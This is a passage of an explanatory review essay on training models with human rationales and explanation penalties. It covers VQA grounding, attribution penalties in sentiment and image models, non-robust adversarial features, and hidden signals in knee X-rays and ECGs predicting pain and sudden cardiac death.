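| VisFIS | 57.6% | 68.8% |

Every method helped once the inputs were correct, even training attention weights, which Selvaraju and colleagues had found ineffective. VisFIS added 6.3 points instead of 1.7. Correcting the inputs without any penalty added slightly more, 6.6 points.

This is a good reply to the claim that such methods can't work, but it doesn't overturn the random-cue result. Reich and Schultz report no test with random cues, so regularisation could still explain HINT's gain of 1.6 points. They also found no consistent benefit on VQA-HAT, the dataset with human attention maps. They note that its photographs have sparser annotations than GQA's, which made the correction harder, and that its questions often require common sense as well as looking at an object.

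The shifted tests are also a poor measure of whether a model answers for the right reasons. Reich and Schultz (2024), in *On the Role of Visual Grounding in VQA*, checked whether models relied on the relevant objects when they answered correctly. On VQA-CP v2, a standard model answered 36% of the questions correctly without properly relying on those objects, and only 14% correctly while relying on them. If a model can get most of its correct answers without properly relying on the relevant objects, its score won't show whether it has learned to use them. The original gains are therefore poor evidence of better reasons, and a real change in the reasons could have gone unnoticed.

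### Shuffled fixations

Knights (2026), in *Cognitive Alignment At No Cost*, applied a similar control to a vision transformer, an ordinary image classifier. The human data were maps of where people looked in 10,000 photographs, estimated from how they used a mouse. Knights trained one copy of the network on the correct maps and another on shuffled maps, so that each photograph was paired with the map for a different one. The shuffled maps still reflect general habits, such as looking near the middle of a picture, but are unrelated to what is in the photograph they are paired with.

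The content of the human maps affected the network's attention. Correct maps brought it closer to people's than shuffled maps did on all five measures. They also produced a preference that Knights hadn't trained directly. People look slightly more at small objects than at large ones, while the original network did the opposite. Shuffled maps removed the network's preference for large objects, and correct maps replaced it with a weak preference for small ones, about a third as strong as people's.

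Knights compared the network trained on the correct maps with the original one and found strong statistical support for equal accuracy on ordinary photographs, distorted photographs and photographs of objects in unusual positions. But the training loss had a second term that penalised any change in the network's final summary of the picture, and the part that turns this summary into an answer stayed frozen. If this term worked, accuracy would stay the same whatever happened to attention. The statistical test also left out the network trained on shuffled maps, so it doesn't show whether correct maps affect accuracy differently from wrong ones.

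The result is compatible with the third view, since attention shifted while the answers stayed about as accurate. But Knights measured attention with rollout, the same method the training had guided. Without a second attribution method or a test that hides parts of the picture, the experiment can't show how much the network's use of evidence changed along with its attention.

An older type of network, ResNet-50, did much worse under similar training. Its accuracy fell from 80.3% to 68.7%, and its attributions moved further from the human maps, so the drop can't have come from following people more closely.

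### Guided and unguided attributions

Ferreira and colleagues trained a language model to tell positive from negative sentences in film reviews, with a penalty on the explanations from one attribution method. They then examined the model with other attribution methods, which should have detected any change in the words the model relied on.

The researchers scored each method by the chance that it ranks a highlighted word above an unhighlighted one, so 50 means no relation to the highlights. Penalizing top-layer attention raised its score from 35.6 to 78.6. The score for DecompX, which follows each word's contribution through the whole network to the final answer, barely changed, from 58.5 to 58.4. Only the top layer's attention moved closer to the highlights. The same happens in the two-word example, where the lower layer has already mixed the words.

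The table shows this and their other main results, averaged over 15 training runs. "Soft" means the usual penalty, and "strict" means the ceiling on explanation loss described earlier. F1, given here out of 100, measures accuracy, accounting for both missed cases and false alarms.

| Training | Guided method's agreement | DecompX agreement | F1, familiar sentences | F1, long film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
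| No penalty | – | 58.5 | 94.4 | 91.0 |
| Soft, top-layer attention | 35.6 → 78.6 | 58.4 | 94.3 | 93.1 |
| Soft, attention rollout | 27.9 → 28.7 | 58.6 | 94.1 | 92.7 |
| Soft, input times gradient | 50.7 → 53.8 | 58.0 | 94.1 | 91.1 |
| Strict, top-layer attention | 35.6 → 87.6 | 57.6 | 94.5 | 90.6 |
| Strict, attention rollout | 27.9 → 89.1 | 76.9 | 91.1 | 89.6 |
| Strict, input times gradient | 50.7 → 81.5 | 61.3 | 91.6 | 75.8 |

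The soft penalty on attention improved the average score on long film reviews by 2.1 points, but apparently without making the model rely more on the highlighted words. Part of the improvement came because fewer training runs generalised badly, as one would expect from regularisation.

Rollout and input times gradient depend on more of the network, so they are harder to satisfy by changing one part of it. Training with a soft penalty barely changed them. Accuracy fell only a little, and most of the explanation loss remained.

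These results weaken some of the better evidence for the first view. Joshi and colleagues found a large gain on long film reviews using a soft penalty on input times gradient, but they averaged only three runs. With 15 runs, Ferreira and colleagues saw almost no change from a similar penalty, so much of that gain may have been chance. Joshi and colleagues' gains on other tests may still be real, but better accuracy on unfamiliar reviews isn't enough to show that a model has adopted human reasons.

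Ferreira and colleagues found no clear relation across training runs between how closely a model agreed with the highlights and how well it generalised. Better-placed attributions were similarly a poor guide to generalisation in the earlier chest X-ray work.

### The cost of strict enforcement

The strict ceiling produced a real change when the guided method covered the whole network. With rollout, agreement rose on all the other methods, including from 58.5 to 76.9 on DecompX. With input times gradient, agreement on DecompX rose only to 61.3, but agreement on ALTI, which also traces words through all the layers, rose from 59.0 to 74.8. A strict ceiling on top-layer attention did not change agreement on DecompX.

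Changing the other attributions lowered performance. With input times gradient, F1 fell from 94.4 to 91.6 on familiar sentences and from 91.0 to 75.8 on long film reviews. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that relying too heavily on highlighted words makes a model generalise worse.

The second view predicts a loss of valid evidence, and this could be an example. If people highlight "funny" in "less funny than the trailer", a model that uses only that word will get the review wrong. A long review also contains many remarks that bear on the verdict without sounding like praise or complaint, and a model that has learned to depend on a few strong words may miss them.

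But the training may have failed. The ceiling on input times gradient made training unstable, and only about one run in three reduced both losses. Even among the 15 runs that were averaged, scores on long film reviews had a standard deviation of 15.1, compared with 4.4 for ordinary training. If scores fell because the model consistently lost evidence, they should have fallen by a similar amount in most runs.

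The comparison with rollout also points to poor training. Rollout moved DecompX much further towards the highlights, yet lowered F1 on long film reviews by only 1.4 points. If reliance on highlighted words had caused the 15-point fall, rollout should have caused a large fall too. Rollout's 3.3-point drop on familiar sentences is more likely to reflect lost evidence, since the 15 runs agreed closely. But the target may have caused even that drop, because it gives every highlighted word in a sentence the same weight, and a good model might need "masterpiece" to count for more than "nice".

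To tell these explanations apart, researchers could train a new model on the highlighted words alone, with no explanation penalty, and test it on the highlighted words of new reviews. If it still scored about 94 on familiar sentences, the highlights would contain enough evidence, and the constraint would have caused the fall. If it scored about 91, missing evidence could account for most of the fall. They would need to check that the pattern of highlighting doesn't reveal the answer, a problem Carton and colleagues found in one of their datasets. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025) examines the related question of whether rationales that support the answer well on their own are also more useful for guiding attention.

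A second control would keep the strict ceiling but replace the human highlights with the attributions of an ordinary trained model. That model already satisfies such a ceiling while scoring 94.4, so a new model could satisfy it without giving up any evidence. If F1 fell anyway, poor optimisation would be the cause.

### Testing what the model can do

Attribution methods can disagree, so a more direct approach is to remove evidence and see what the model can still do. In 2026, Dembinsky and colleagues built a dataset for this by pasting pictures of clothing onto unrelated photographs and adding a shortcut. The shortcut was a coloured patch in the corner, the kind of background, or a tint over the whole image, and it matched the type of clothing in up to 95% of the training images. After training, they tested each network on images with only the clothing and on images with only the shortcut.

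The most reliable improvement came from also training the network on copies of the images with everything but the clothing blanked out. This raised average accuracy by up to 4.8 points when the shortcut no longer matched the clothing. It also made networks better at recognising the clothing alone and less able to answer from the patch or background alone. It worked less well when the shortcut was the tint, which also covers the clothing.

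Penalties on attributions had smaller and less consistent effects on these tests, even though they moved the attributions more. Their best average gain, 1.6 points, is probably an overestimate, because the researchers chose each penalty's weight by its score on the shifted test. The training had guided input gradients, and agreement with the clothing masks carried over mainly to other gradient-based methods. It carried over only weakly to methods that hide parts of the image and measure how the output changes.

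With the patch shortcut at 95%, training with all the VisFIS losses combined made the network more accurate and less dependent on the patch, and moved its attributions onto the clothing. But the attributions became worse at predicting which pixels would change the answer if replaced. Dembinsky and colleagues suggest that the training had shifted the explanation towards the clothing more than it had shifted the network's behaviour. An observer who saw only the attributions would have overestimated how much the patch's influence had fallen.

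One possible remedy is to make the attribution penalty harder to satisfy without changing how the model makes predictions. In *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025) argue that common attributions are too unreliable to be a good training target, and propose a loss that also makes them robust. For example, a network with the staircase response to shade has a gradient of zero at the training shades but a large one nearby, so a penalty that covered nearby shades could detect the network's dependence on shade. Their method made 20% fewer test errors than the best earlier methods.

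If a penalty does change what the model uses, it may also suppress valid evidence. Dembinsky and colleagues' blanked-out backgrounds reduced the influence of shortcuts outside the clothing, and would presumably also reduce the influence of valid features there. Their dataset can't measure that loss because its backgrounds contain no valid evidence about the clothing.

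## Are the signals people miss real and stable?

If an explanation penalty works as intended, the model stops using any signal that people didn't mark. If those signals were mostly shortcuts, the model loses little and the first view is right, but if many of them were valid, the second view is right. Researchers have studied such signals in ordinary photographs, where they can alter patterns that people can't see, and in medical scans, where they can check a model against something other than a doctor's judgement.

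### Training on labels that look wrong

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly to make a model give a wrong answer. The change to a photograph can be too small for people to notice, yet a network that labelled the original a panda may label the altered copy a gibbon with near certainty. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that these errors often come from real patterns in the data that people can't see, whereas many researchers had thought of them as defects in the networks.

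They define a feature as any function *f* that turns an image *x* into a number, scaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. With two classes, labelled *y* = +1 and *y* = −1, a feature is useful if

E[*y* · *f*(*x*)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

where E means the average over all images. It is robustly useful if the average stays positive after an adversary makes the worst permitted change δ to each image:

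E[min over δ of *y* · *f*(*x* + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

A non-robust feature is one that passes the first test but fails the second.

Suppose two features both score 0.6 on the first test. One is the length of an animal's ears, and an imperceptible change to the image can lower its score by at most 0.1, to 0.5. The other adds up faint differences in brightness across thousands of pixels. Tiny changes to all those pixels can lower its score by 0.9, to −0.3, so that it points to the wrong class. Nothing in ordinary training favors ear length, because the two features are equally good on unaltered images.

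Ilyas and colleagues tested whether non-robust features alone could support classification by building a training set in which the visible content of a picture did not help predict its label. They first trained an ordinary network on photographs. Then, for each training photograph, they picked a new class at random, altered the pixels slightly until the network assigned the picture to that class, and changed the label to match. A picture that still looked like a dog might now have the label "cat". They trained a new network on these altered pictures and tested it on ordinary photographs with the right labels.

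A person who studied this training set would learn nothing about what cats look like, but the new network still classified 63.3% of the CIFAR-10 test photographs correctly. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so guessing would score 10%.

With random labels, the network might still have learned from features people can see, because the alterations may have added faint traces of the new class that were visible in principle. The researchers therefore made a second version in which the new label depended on the old one, so that, for example, every dog was labelled a cat. Visible features now predicted the training labels but gave the wrong label for every test photograph, so a network that had learned only from them would have scored close to zero on the test.

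| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered photographs, random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered photographs, new labels by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Some critics replied that the alterations passed on what the first network had learned from correct labels. Ilyas and colleagues agreed, but pointed out that the alterations could pass on only what it had learned about non-robust features.

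They also concluded that if a model relies on such features, a method that makes its explanations look sensible to people will hide part of what it uses. To get explanations that are both sensible and accurate, people have to change what the model learns.

Adversarial training uses pictures altered to mislead the network as much as possible, so features that small alterations can reverse stop being helpful. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) found that on CIFAR-10 this training raised accuracy on altered pictures from 0.7% to 61.6% but lowered accuracy on ordinary ones from 94.1% to 87.8%. Communications of the ACM describes a similar loss of accuracy when researchers at Carnegie Mellon University filtered the fine detail out of images. So networks do worse without these features, at least on familiar kinds of pictures.

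That still doesn't make the features valid, because the test photographs came from the same collections as the training ones. If most of the ship pictures in a collection came from one model of camera, the faint noise from its sensor would be useful for recognising ships, but it would also be a shortcut.

### Do the features help other kinds of learning?

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) argue that usefulness for classification is weak evidence that a feature is real. A meaningless pattern stamped on every training picture of a cat would also help a network classify those pictures. They propose that a real feature should help with several kinds of learning.

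The researchers used Ilyas and colleagues' method to build two datasets, one from the features that an adversarially trained network used and one from those that an ordinary network used. They trained networks on each dataset in four ways. One was ordinary training with labels. The other three used no labels and taught networks to match altered copies of the same picture, to fill in hidden patches, or to remove added noise. They then trained a simple classifier on each network's internal numbers and compared its accuracy with that of the same procedure on the original photographs.

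On CIFAR-10, the robust features kept at least 79.1% of the original accuracy under all four kinds of training, but the non-robust ones kept as little as 30.7%. On Tiny-ImageNet, a harder image dataset, the non-robust features kept 64.5% of the original accuracy when the model was trained with labels but only 14.1% when it was trained to remove noise. The robust features kept 88.0% and 86.1%, respectively. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are closer to shortcuts that work for one kind of training.

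But this is a strange test of validity, because a network that fills in missing patches or removes noise mainly has to represent whatever accounts for most of the picture. A faint pattern makes up little of the picture, so the network may ignore it even if the pattern predicts the label perfectly. A small early sign of disease on a scan could fail the test this way. A hospital needs to know whether a feature still predicts disease in other patients and on other scanners, which the experiment doesn't address.

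### Patterns in the data and defects in one network

Ilyas and colleagues acknowledged that some adversarial examples don't exploit useful features. Crawford and colleagues call these adversarial bugs, meaning blind spots of a single network, and developed a way to tell them from the rest. An alteration that changes a real feature of the data should also affect other networks trained on the same data.

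For each network they attacked, they trained four more of the same design from different random starts. They measured how much an alteration changed the four networks' average output, and divided this by the typical difference in output between ordinary pictures from the two classes. A score of 1 means the alteration affected the four networks about as much as swapping in a real picture of the other class. A score near 0 means it fooled only the network under attack.

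The mixture depended on the size of the alteration. The share of successful alterations that scored below 0.10 was 64.3% when the researchers could change each brightness value, on a scale of 0 to 255, by only 1. It fell to 39.6% for changes of up to 3, 14.5% for changes of up to 5, and 0.2% for changes of up to 8. The smallest alterations therefore mostly exploited defects, while slightly larger ones exploited features that the networks shared.

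Crawford and colleagues also repeated the relabelling experiment, and their networks scored 62.0% with random labels and 33.4% with the fixed rule. When they repeated it with alterations designed to fool one network but not the others, the scores fell to 11.3% and 7.8%, about the same as guessing. This control supports the original claim because it suggests that what the second network learned came from the data, not from quirks of the first network.

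Networks can agree on a feature that isn't valid, though, because models trained on the same records can learn the same shortcut, as several did with the asthma rule.

Crawford and colleagues also found that visible and invisible features are hard to separate. Ilyas and colleagues had trained an ordinary network on a dataset meant to contain only robust features, and reported that it resisted alterations to the pictures. In the 2026 replication, such a network was right on 42.2% of pictures with changes of up to 3, but on only 2.0% with changes of up to 8. Li and colleagues had found a similar weakness, and questioned whether robust features exist in real photographs at all. Crawford and colleagues attribute the weakness to the network going back to non-robust features, since networks can build robust features out of many non-robust ones. A person can see a dog's ear, but a network may detect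 it by adding up faint cues that nobody can see, and a mask around the ear would still let the network use all of those cues.

### Artefacts

*Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (Buckner, 2020) describes artefacts, a third possibility in a debate that has so far treated a pattern as either a real signal or noise. An artefact is a regular pattern produced by the interaction between the world and whatever is observing it. A lens flare in a photograph, for example, gives information about where the light is coming from but isn't an object in the scene.

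In Buckner's other example, sunlight flickering through the trees of one forest on a cycling route in Germany reliably gave Buckner a migraine aura, a jagged blind spot that spreads across the field of vision. Buckner had no auras elsewhere in Germany, so an aura perfectly predicted being in that forest on a sunny day. But Buckner's visual system produced the aura, which was not a property of the forest.

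A neural network may produce artefacts of its own, and Buckner doesn't think people should automatically discard them. Someone who understands lens flares can use one to locate the sun without mistaking it for an object. But an artefact that nobody understands can mislead people, for instance when conditions change.

A pattern can be real even if people can't see it. Many birds have four types of colour receptor and can see contrasts in plumage that most people can't. A biologist who ignored those contrasts might never work out why a mating display succeeds.

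Buckner also discusses two kinds of non-robust feature that Gabriel Goh distinguished. One is a collection of weak cues that together predict well, and scientists might want to keep these. The other is a mixture of a good robust feature and useless noise. It predicts less well than the robust feature alone, so banning it wouldn't make predictions worse. However, Ilyas and colleagues argue that such mixtures can't explain their results, because if they did, the networks in their relabelling experiment would have failed on ordinary photographs.

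Buckner suggests identifying artefacts by checking whether different methods find the same pattern, and whether changing the pattern changes the outcome. Medication might have removed the aura, but it wouldn't have changed the forest. Buckner accepts that the second test may be too strict for some sciences. That test would exclude night-time brightness as a predictor of tides, since floodlighting a beach doesn't raise the water.

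Photographs are a limited test of whether the signals people miss are real and stable because, as with film reviews, the right answer depends on what people see. Medical scans are a better test.

### Pain in a knee X-ray

Black patients in the United States report more knee pain than other patients whose X-rays show arthritis of the same severity. Causes outside the knee, such as stress, might explain this. The five-level scale that radiologists usually use to grade severity might also miss some of the damage, because it was developed decades ago on white British populations.

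In 2021 researchers tested the second explanation by training a network to predict patients' own pain scores from their knee X-rays, instead of the radiologists' grades. They developed the network on 2,877 people who had knee arthritis or were at high risk of it, and tested it on another 1,295. On a 100-point scale, Black patients' pain was 10.6 points worse on average. Adjusting for the radiologists' grade reduced the gap to 9.7 points, while adjusting for the network's score reduced it to 6.1. The network's score also explained more of the pain gaps by income and education than the radiologists' grade did.

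| Patients compared | Pain gap, in points | Share explained by the grade | Share explained by the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black and other patients | 10.6 | 9% | 43% |
| Lower and higher income | 4.2 | 16% | 32% |
| Without and with a college degree | 5.3 | 8% | 30% |

These figures are shares of the gaps between groups. The network explained only 16% of the variation in pain between individual knees, compared with 10% for the grade.

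The researchers checked in several ways whether the network relied on shortcuts. It predicted pain better than the grade within each racial group, so inferring race from the X-rays and predicting more pain for Black patients cannot fully explain its advantage. They also trained it on four of the study's five recruitment sites and tested it on the fifth, repeating this for every site. On average, it explained 13% of the variation in pain and 31% of the racial gap at the new site, compared with 10% and 7% for the grade. This is better evidence of stability than the photograph experiments, although all five sites belonged to the same American study.

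The network might simply have combined known features in a better way. Radiologists had scored 19 features of the X-rays, including the overall grade, and together these explained 73% of the variation in the network's score. But the remaining 27% also predicted pain. When the researchers held the 19 features constant, the relation between the network's score and pain hardly changed (the slope was 0.95 instead of 0.94). These figures imply that the network added about

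0.16 × 0.27 × (0.95/0.94)² ≈ 0.044

or 4.4% of the variation in pain, beyond what a weighted sum of the 19 features could explain.

Some of that 4.4% may be visible to radiologists. Most of the features had been scored only for people who developed arthritis in at least one knee during the study, and the researchers entered zeros for everyone else. They also compared the network with existing scales, not with radiologists who were trying to predict pain. The network used something that the scores left out, but the researchers couldn't determine what it was.

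The signal could still matter to patients, because those with worse grades are more likely to get a knee replacement. The researchers simulated a rule that offered surgery to patients with severe pain and severe arthritis. When they used the network's score instead of the grade, the share of Black patients' knees that qualified rose from 11% to 22%, even though the number of knees classed as severe stayed the same.

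### Race in the same kinds of image

*Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* (2023) discusses the knee study alongside another surprising result, from *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (2022). Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from X-rays, CT scans and mammograms, a task radiologists generally believe is almost impossible.

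Networks trained on one collection of chest X-rays identified Black patients in other collections with AUCs of 0.96 to 0.98. To find out how, the researchers tested possible cues. Body-mass index alone gave an AUC of only 0.55, patients' diagnoses gave at most 0.61, and the best model combining age, sex, disease and body build reached 0.65. Removing the brightest parts of the X-rays, including bone, made little difference. Networks could also identify race from images filtered so heavily that the radiologists on the team couldn't tell they were X-rays.

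Other variables may still explain part of models' ability to predict race from medical images. In one experiment by Gichoya and colleagues, the AUC was only 0.75 after they trained a model on data with diseases equally distributed. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* (Duffy, Clarke and colleagues, 2022) studied predictions of age, sex and race from more than 500,000 heart ultrasound videos and, as its title indicates, found that confounders played a role.

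Whatever the signal is, it persists across hospitals, and a diagnostic model could misuse it. Suppose doctors have missed a disease more often in Black patients, so the records understate how many of them had it. A model trained on those records can lower its loss by detecting race and predicting less disease for Black patients. The signal would predict recorded diagnoses at any hospital with the same bias, so testing the model at new hospitals might not reveal that the signal is an invalid guide to who is ill.

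Gichoya and colleagues worried that diagnostic models might do this, but didn't show it. Their worry came from earlier research, which had found that chest X-ray models were more likely to wrongly identify Black and female patients as healthy. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (2025) reports a similar pattern in a more recent model, which missed disease more often in female, younger and Black patients. These disparities were larger than those of radiologists. The model's internal numbers also contained much more information about race than radiologists could get from the images. These findings fit the concern, but they don't prove that the information about race caused the missed diagnoses.

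In most cases, a network could identify race from one-ninth of an X-ray almost as well as from the whole image, and both the lungs and the areas around them contained the signal. A human-drawn mask, such as an outline of the lungs, would therefore let the signal through. Gichoya and colleagues doubt that technical methods will remove the signal, and recommend checking models' performance separately for each racial group.

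### Would a penalty have removed the knee signal?

The knee study changed the training label from the radiologists' grades to the patients' pain, and it didn't use an explanation penalty. It therefore shows that X-rays contain evidence missing from those grades, but not that rationale supervision would have stopped a network from using that evidence.

Training on human labels can cause a similar loss, even without rationales. The researchers also trained a network of the same design to predict the grade, and it explained 87% of the variation in grades. This training doesn't reward learning signs of pain that don't affect the grade. If the network missed those signs, the cause would be the label rather than a penalty on its explanations.

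A penalty might also have left the signal intact. In the published example image, the network relied mainly on the space inside the knee joint and its surroundings, which radiologists already consider important. A permitting mask drawn around the joint would probably include that area. A concept bottleneck restricted to the 19 scored features would more likely exclude the signal, and the 4.4% figure roughly indicates the loss. The actual loss could be smaller if the bottleneck's final step combined the features more flexibly than a weighted sum does, or if the predicted features leaked extra information.

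The researchers did use human knowledge in training, but in a different way. They had the network predict the 19 features as well as pain, with the loss

(pain − predicted pain)² + λ Σⱼ (feature *j* − predicted feature *j*)²

The second term encourages the network to represent what radiologists already look for. Unlike a permitting mask, it doesn't penalise the network for using anything else, and the network still found evidence beyond the 19 features. Similarly, Carton and colleagues' best text models received tags showing the important words but could still read the rest. Neither result shows that an explanation penalty would have done worse on knee X-rays.

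A direct test would train networks to predict pain from the same X-rays under three conditions: with no restriction, with a mask around the joint, and with a bottleneck of scored features. It would then compare them on data from a site that none of them had trained on. It would also need to measure how well a patient's race can be predicted from each network's internal numbers, because a mask might preserve information about race along with the evidence about pain, and the accuracy of the pain predictions wouldn't show that.

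## Can people learn the signals instead of banning them?

The knee researchers knew that their network used something the standard scores left out, but they couldn't tell radiologists what to look for. If they had, radiologists could have checked whether it was a sign of damage and decided whether to trust it. With a permitting mask or a fixed list of concepts, people make that decision before training. They could instead train the model freely, find out what evidence it uses, and then judge that evidence. If that works, people can add what they learn to their own reasons, so they don't have to choose between human reasons and better answers.

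### Letting an expert choose between models

The method that Ross and colleagues used to overcome the grey squares without human marks is a version of this. Called find-another-explanation, it trains a series of models and penalises each one for using the inputs that mattered most to the earlier ones:

*A*₀ = 0

*A*₁ = *M*(model 0)

*A*₂ = *M*(model 1) ∪ *A*₁

*A* is the table of forbidden inputs from Ross and colleagues' explanation penalty, and ∪ combines two tables. *M* marks every input whose gradient is at least a chosen fraction of the largest gradient for that example. They often set this fraction to 0.67, which tended to mark between 2% and 5% of the inputs. The process stops when accuracy drops or the explanations stop changing. An expert then inspects the models and picks one.

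In the three-cue example, the first model gives the cues weights of 1, 1 and 2, and its gradients have the same proportions. A cutoff of 0.67 therefore marks only the third cue, the shortcut. With a strong enough penalty, the second model uses the other two cues and scores 92.1% whatever happens to the shortcut. Building this same model from human rationales was hard.

But the procedure finds it only because the shortcut is the strongest cue. If the shortcut's strength were 0.5 instead of 2, the first round would mark the two valid cues, and the second model would rely on the shortcut alone. So the expert still has to recognise which model is good.

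On the five-by-five images, the second model switched from the corners to the top row. The third had noisy explanations and did no better than guessing, because no other rule was available. On Iris-Cancer, later models relied less on the flower measurements and did worse in training but better in testing. The researchers also trained models to tell posts in an atheism newsgroup from posts in a Christian one. The words the models relied on changed from round to round and mostly stayed sensible, but test accuracy was unstable.

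An expert can object to a model's use of a word. The newsgroup models associated "church" with Christianity, which is reasonable, but also "edu" with atheism, which probably reflects who had university email addresses. Pixels are harder to judge, and Ross and colleagues acknowledge that gradients are difficult to interpret when individual inputs mean nothing to people. An expert who can't interpret the unfamiliar models may choose the one with the most familiar reasons, which would discard valid evidence just as a mask does.

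### A warning sign in the heartbeat

In June 2026 Obermeyer, Schubert and colleagues published a study in *Nature* that made a network's unfamiliar evidence visible to doctors. The study dealt with sudden cardiac death, which kills about 300,000 people a year in the United States, according to Scientific American's *AI found a hidden heart-risk signal in 100-year-old ECG technology*. An implanted defibrillator can stop many lethal heart rhythms, but doctors struggle to identify who needs one. They mainly rely on an ultrasound measurement of how much blood the heart's left ventricle pumps with each beat. Many people who die suddenly never had the ultrasound or had a normal result, and most defibrillators that doctors implant based on this measurement never fire.

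The researchers linked more than 440,000 Swedish electrocardiograms (ECGs), ten-second recordings of the heart's electrical activity, to death certificates. They trained a standard 64-layer network on some of the recordings to predict who would die. Because the correct answers came from the death certificates, they didn't depend on what a cardiologist had noticed in the recording.

They also tested the model with unusual care. Obermeyer tells the referees in the study's *Peer Review File* that 40% of the data was kept in a "lockbox". The team planned to retrain the model on the other 60%, freeze it, and only then open the lockbox. Patient Care Online's *Artificial Intelligence ECG Model Identifies Patients at Higher Risk* (2026) gives the final results, from 119,541 lockbox recordings of 35,885 patients under 80. The AUC was 0.872. The network flagged 2.2% of the sample as high-risk, and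 this group had a 7.0% yearly rate of sudden cardiac death. Patients with a poor ultrasound result made up 1.9% of the sample and had a yearly rate of 4.6%.

The ultrasound measure had not identified 86.1% of the group the network flagged. This figure makes the standard test look worse than it is, because in the version the referees saw, more than three-quarters of the recordings came from patients with no ultrasound result on record. A better comparison includes only patients whose ultrasound was normal. Among them, the network still found a group with a 6.4% yearly death rate, higher than the rate among patients with a poor ultrasound result.

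To find out what the network was using, the team trained a second, generative network to produce ECGs that the first would score as high-risk. It changed a real patient's low-risk recording step by step into a high-risk version. Many of the changes were familiar to cardiologists, but a slight slurring at the end of a wave in the aVL lead was new to the medical literature. This lead is one of the twelve electrical views of the heart in a standard ECG. The slurring suggested that the signal was breaking up as it travelled through the heart muscle.

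A morphed recording shows what raises the model's score, but that feature could be a shortcut. The slur became a candidate for a valid feature because doctors could look for it in real patients and compare it with other evidence. MRI scans of some high-risk patients showed subtle, widespread scarring of a kind that can disturb the heart's signals. Obermeyer told Scientific American that the link to scarring is preliminary and that nobody has confirmed it with biopsies.

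### What the referees questioned

The researchers tested the network on data from a large US health system and a hospital registry in Taiwan. In the US data, it predicted two dangerous heart rhythms, ventricular fibrillation and ventricular tachycardia, with an AUC of 0.822. Among the 2.2% of recordings it rated riskiest, 29.1% were followed by one of these rhythms within a year, compared with 3.8% overall. In Taiwan, its AUC was 0.767 for distinguishing patients who later had a cardiac arrest caused by an abnormal rhythm from other patients.

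One referee objected that neither dataset matched the Swedish one. The US records showed dangerous rhythms instead of deaths, and the Taiwanese patients had all come to an emergency department. The referee called these tests "forced" and suggested moving them to the supplement or dropping them. The researchers kept them in the main text, arguing that every definition of sudden cardiac death has weaknesses and that success on several is more convincing than success on one. This is a fair defence if the question is whether the signal survives a distribution shift, because a quirk of Swedish equipment or death certificates would be unlikely to predict heart rhythms recorded in the United States.

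The risk threshold didn't transfer as well as the ranking of patients. In the revised manuscript, the threshold that flagged 1.8% of Swedish recordings flagged 22.6% of American ones. The researchers attribute this to a sicker population with a wider spread of risk, and the flagged Americans did have a high rate of dangerous rhythms, 10.9% a year. A hospital would still need to decide how many patients it could follow up.

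The other main objection was that the slur might not be new. A missing wave in aVL also tends to accompany a known fault in the heart's wiring, which doctors detect from the axis, the overall direction of the electrical signal. The researchers responded with regressions that described the slur with two simple numbers and held the axis and other standard measurements constant. In aVL, a typical difference in the first number was associated with about as large a difference in sudden deaths as a typical difference in the axis (coefficients of 0.10 and 0.08). The second number didn't detectably improve the prediction of deaths, but it did help predict dangerous rhythms.

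A referee also asked how much of the network's performance came from aVL. The slur measures worked about as well in most other leads, which surprised the researchers. In aVL, each measure alone had an AUC of only 0.58, compared with 0.84 for the full network at that stage. Familiar features account for some of the difference, but the two slur measures capture only a small part of what the network used. People noticed the change in aVL because it was easiest to see there, but the useful information was spread across the whole recording. Translating what a network uses into a visible sign therefore tends to filter out information that people can't easily see.

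Patient Care Online reports that high-risk patients who already had defibrillators were 54.4% less likely to die than expected. But doctors had chosen those patients, and may have known things about them that weren't in the records. Only a randomised trial can show whether giving defibrillators to the patients the network flags would save lives. Sumeet Chugh, a cardiologist who wasn't involved in the study, told Scientific American that much more research is needed before doctors use such findings to select patients.

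### Which constraints would have hidden the slur?

The researchers didn't train any version of the network on human rationales, so the following is an inference. A mask that let the network use the main spike of each heartbeat in all twelve leads would also have let it use the slur, because the slur occurs at the end of that spike.

A concept bottleneck limited to standard ECG measurements would probably have hidden the slur. The researchers' regressions controlled for a list of such measurements, including heart rate, the length of each part of the heartbeat and the electrical axis. The first slur measure still predicted sudden death, so it carried information that a weighted sum of the listed measurements lacked. Leakage might have let some of that information through the bottleneck, but nobody would have had a reason to look for a slur.

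Restricting the network to a single lead would also have made it perform considerably worse. In response to the referee, the researchers trained twelve more networks, each on one lead. The table compares three of them with the full network. Its figures come from the reviewed version of the study, in which the high-risk group is the top 1.8%.

| Input | AUC | Yearly sudden deaths in the high-risk group |
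|---|---|---|
| All twelve leads | 0.84 | 6.1% |
| Lead aVL only | 0.79 | 3.0% |
| Lead III only | 0.78 | 2.1% |
| Lead V5 only | 0.82 | 4.7% |

If cardiologists had drawn a permitting mask around the place where the slur is most visible, the AUC would have fallen by only 0.05, but the death rate among the patients the network ranked at highest risk would have halved. The network would have been much worse at finding the patients in most danger. AUC averages over all pairs of patients, so a large loss among the few at the top can have little effect on it.

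The choice of training label probably mattered more than any of these restrictions. As in the knee study, a network trained to copy specialists' readings would have been unlikely to learn a sign they had never described. Now that specialists have described the slur, someone could add it to a list of concepts and train a bottleneck that uses it. But an unconstrained model had to find the slur first, because a bottleneck limited to the concepts specialists already had would have missed it.

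### Teaching chess grandmasters

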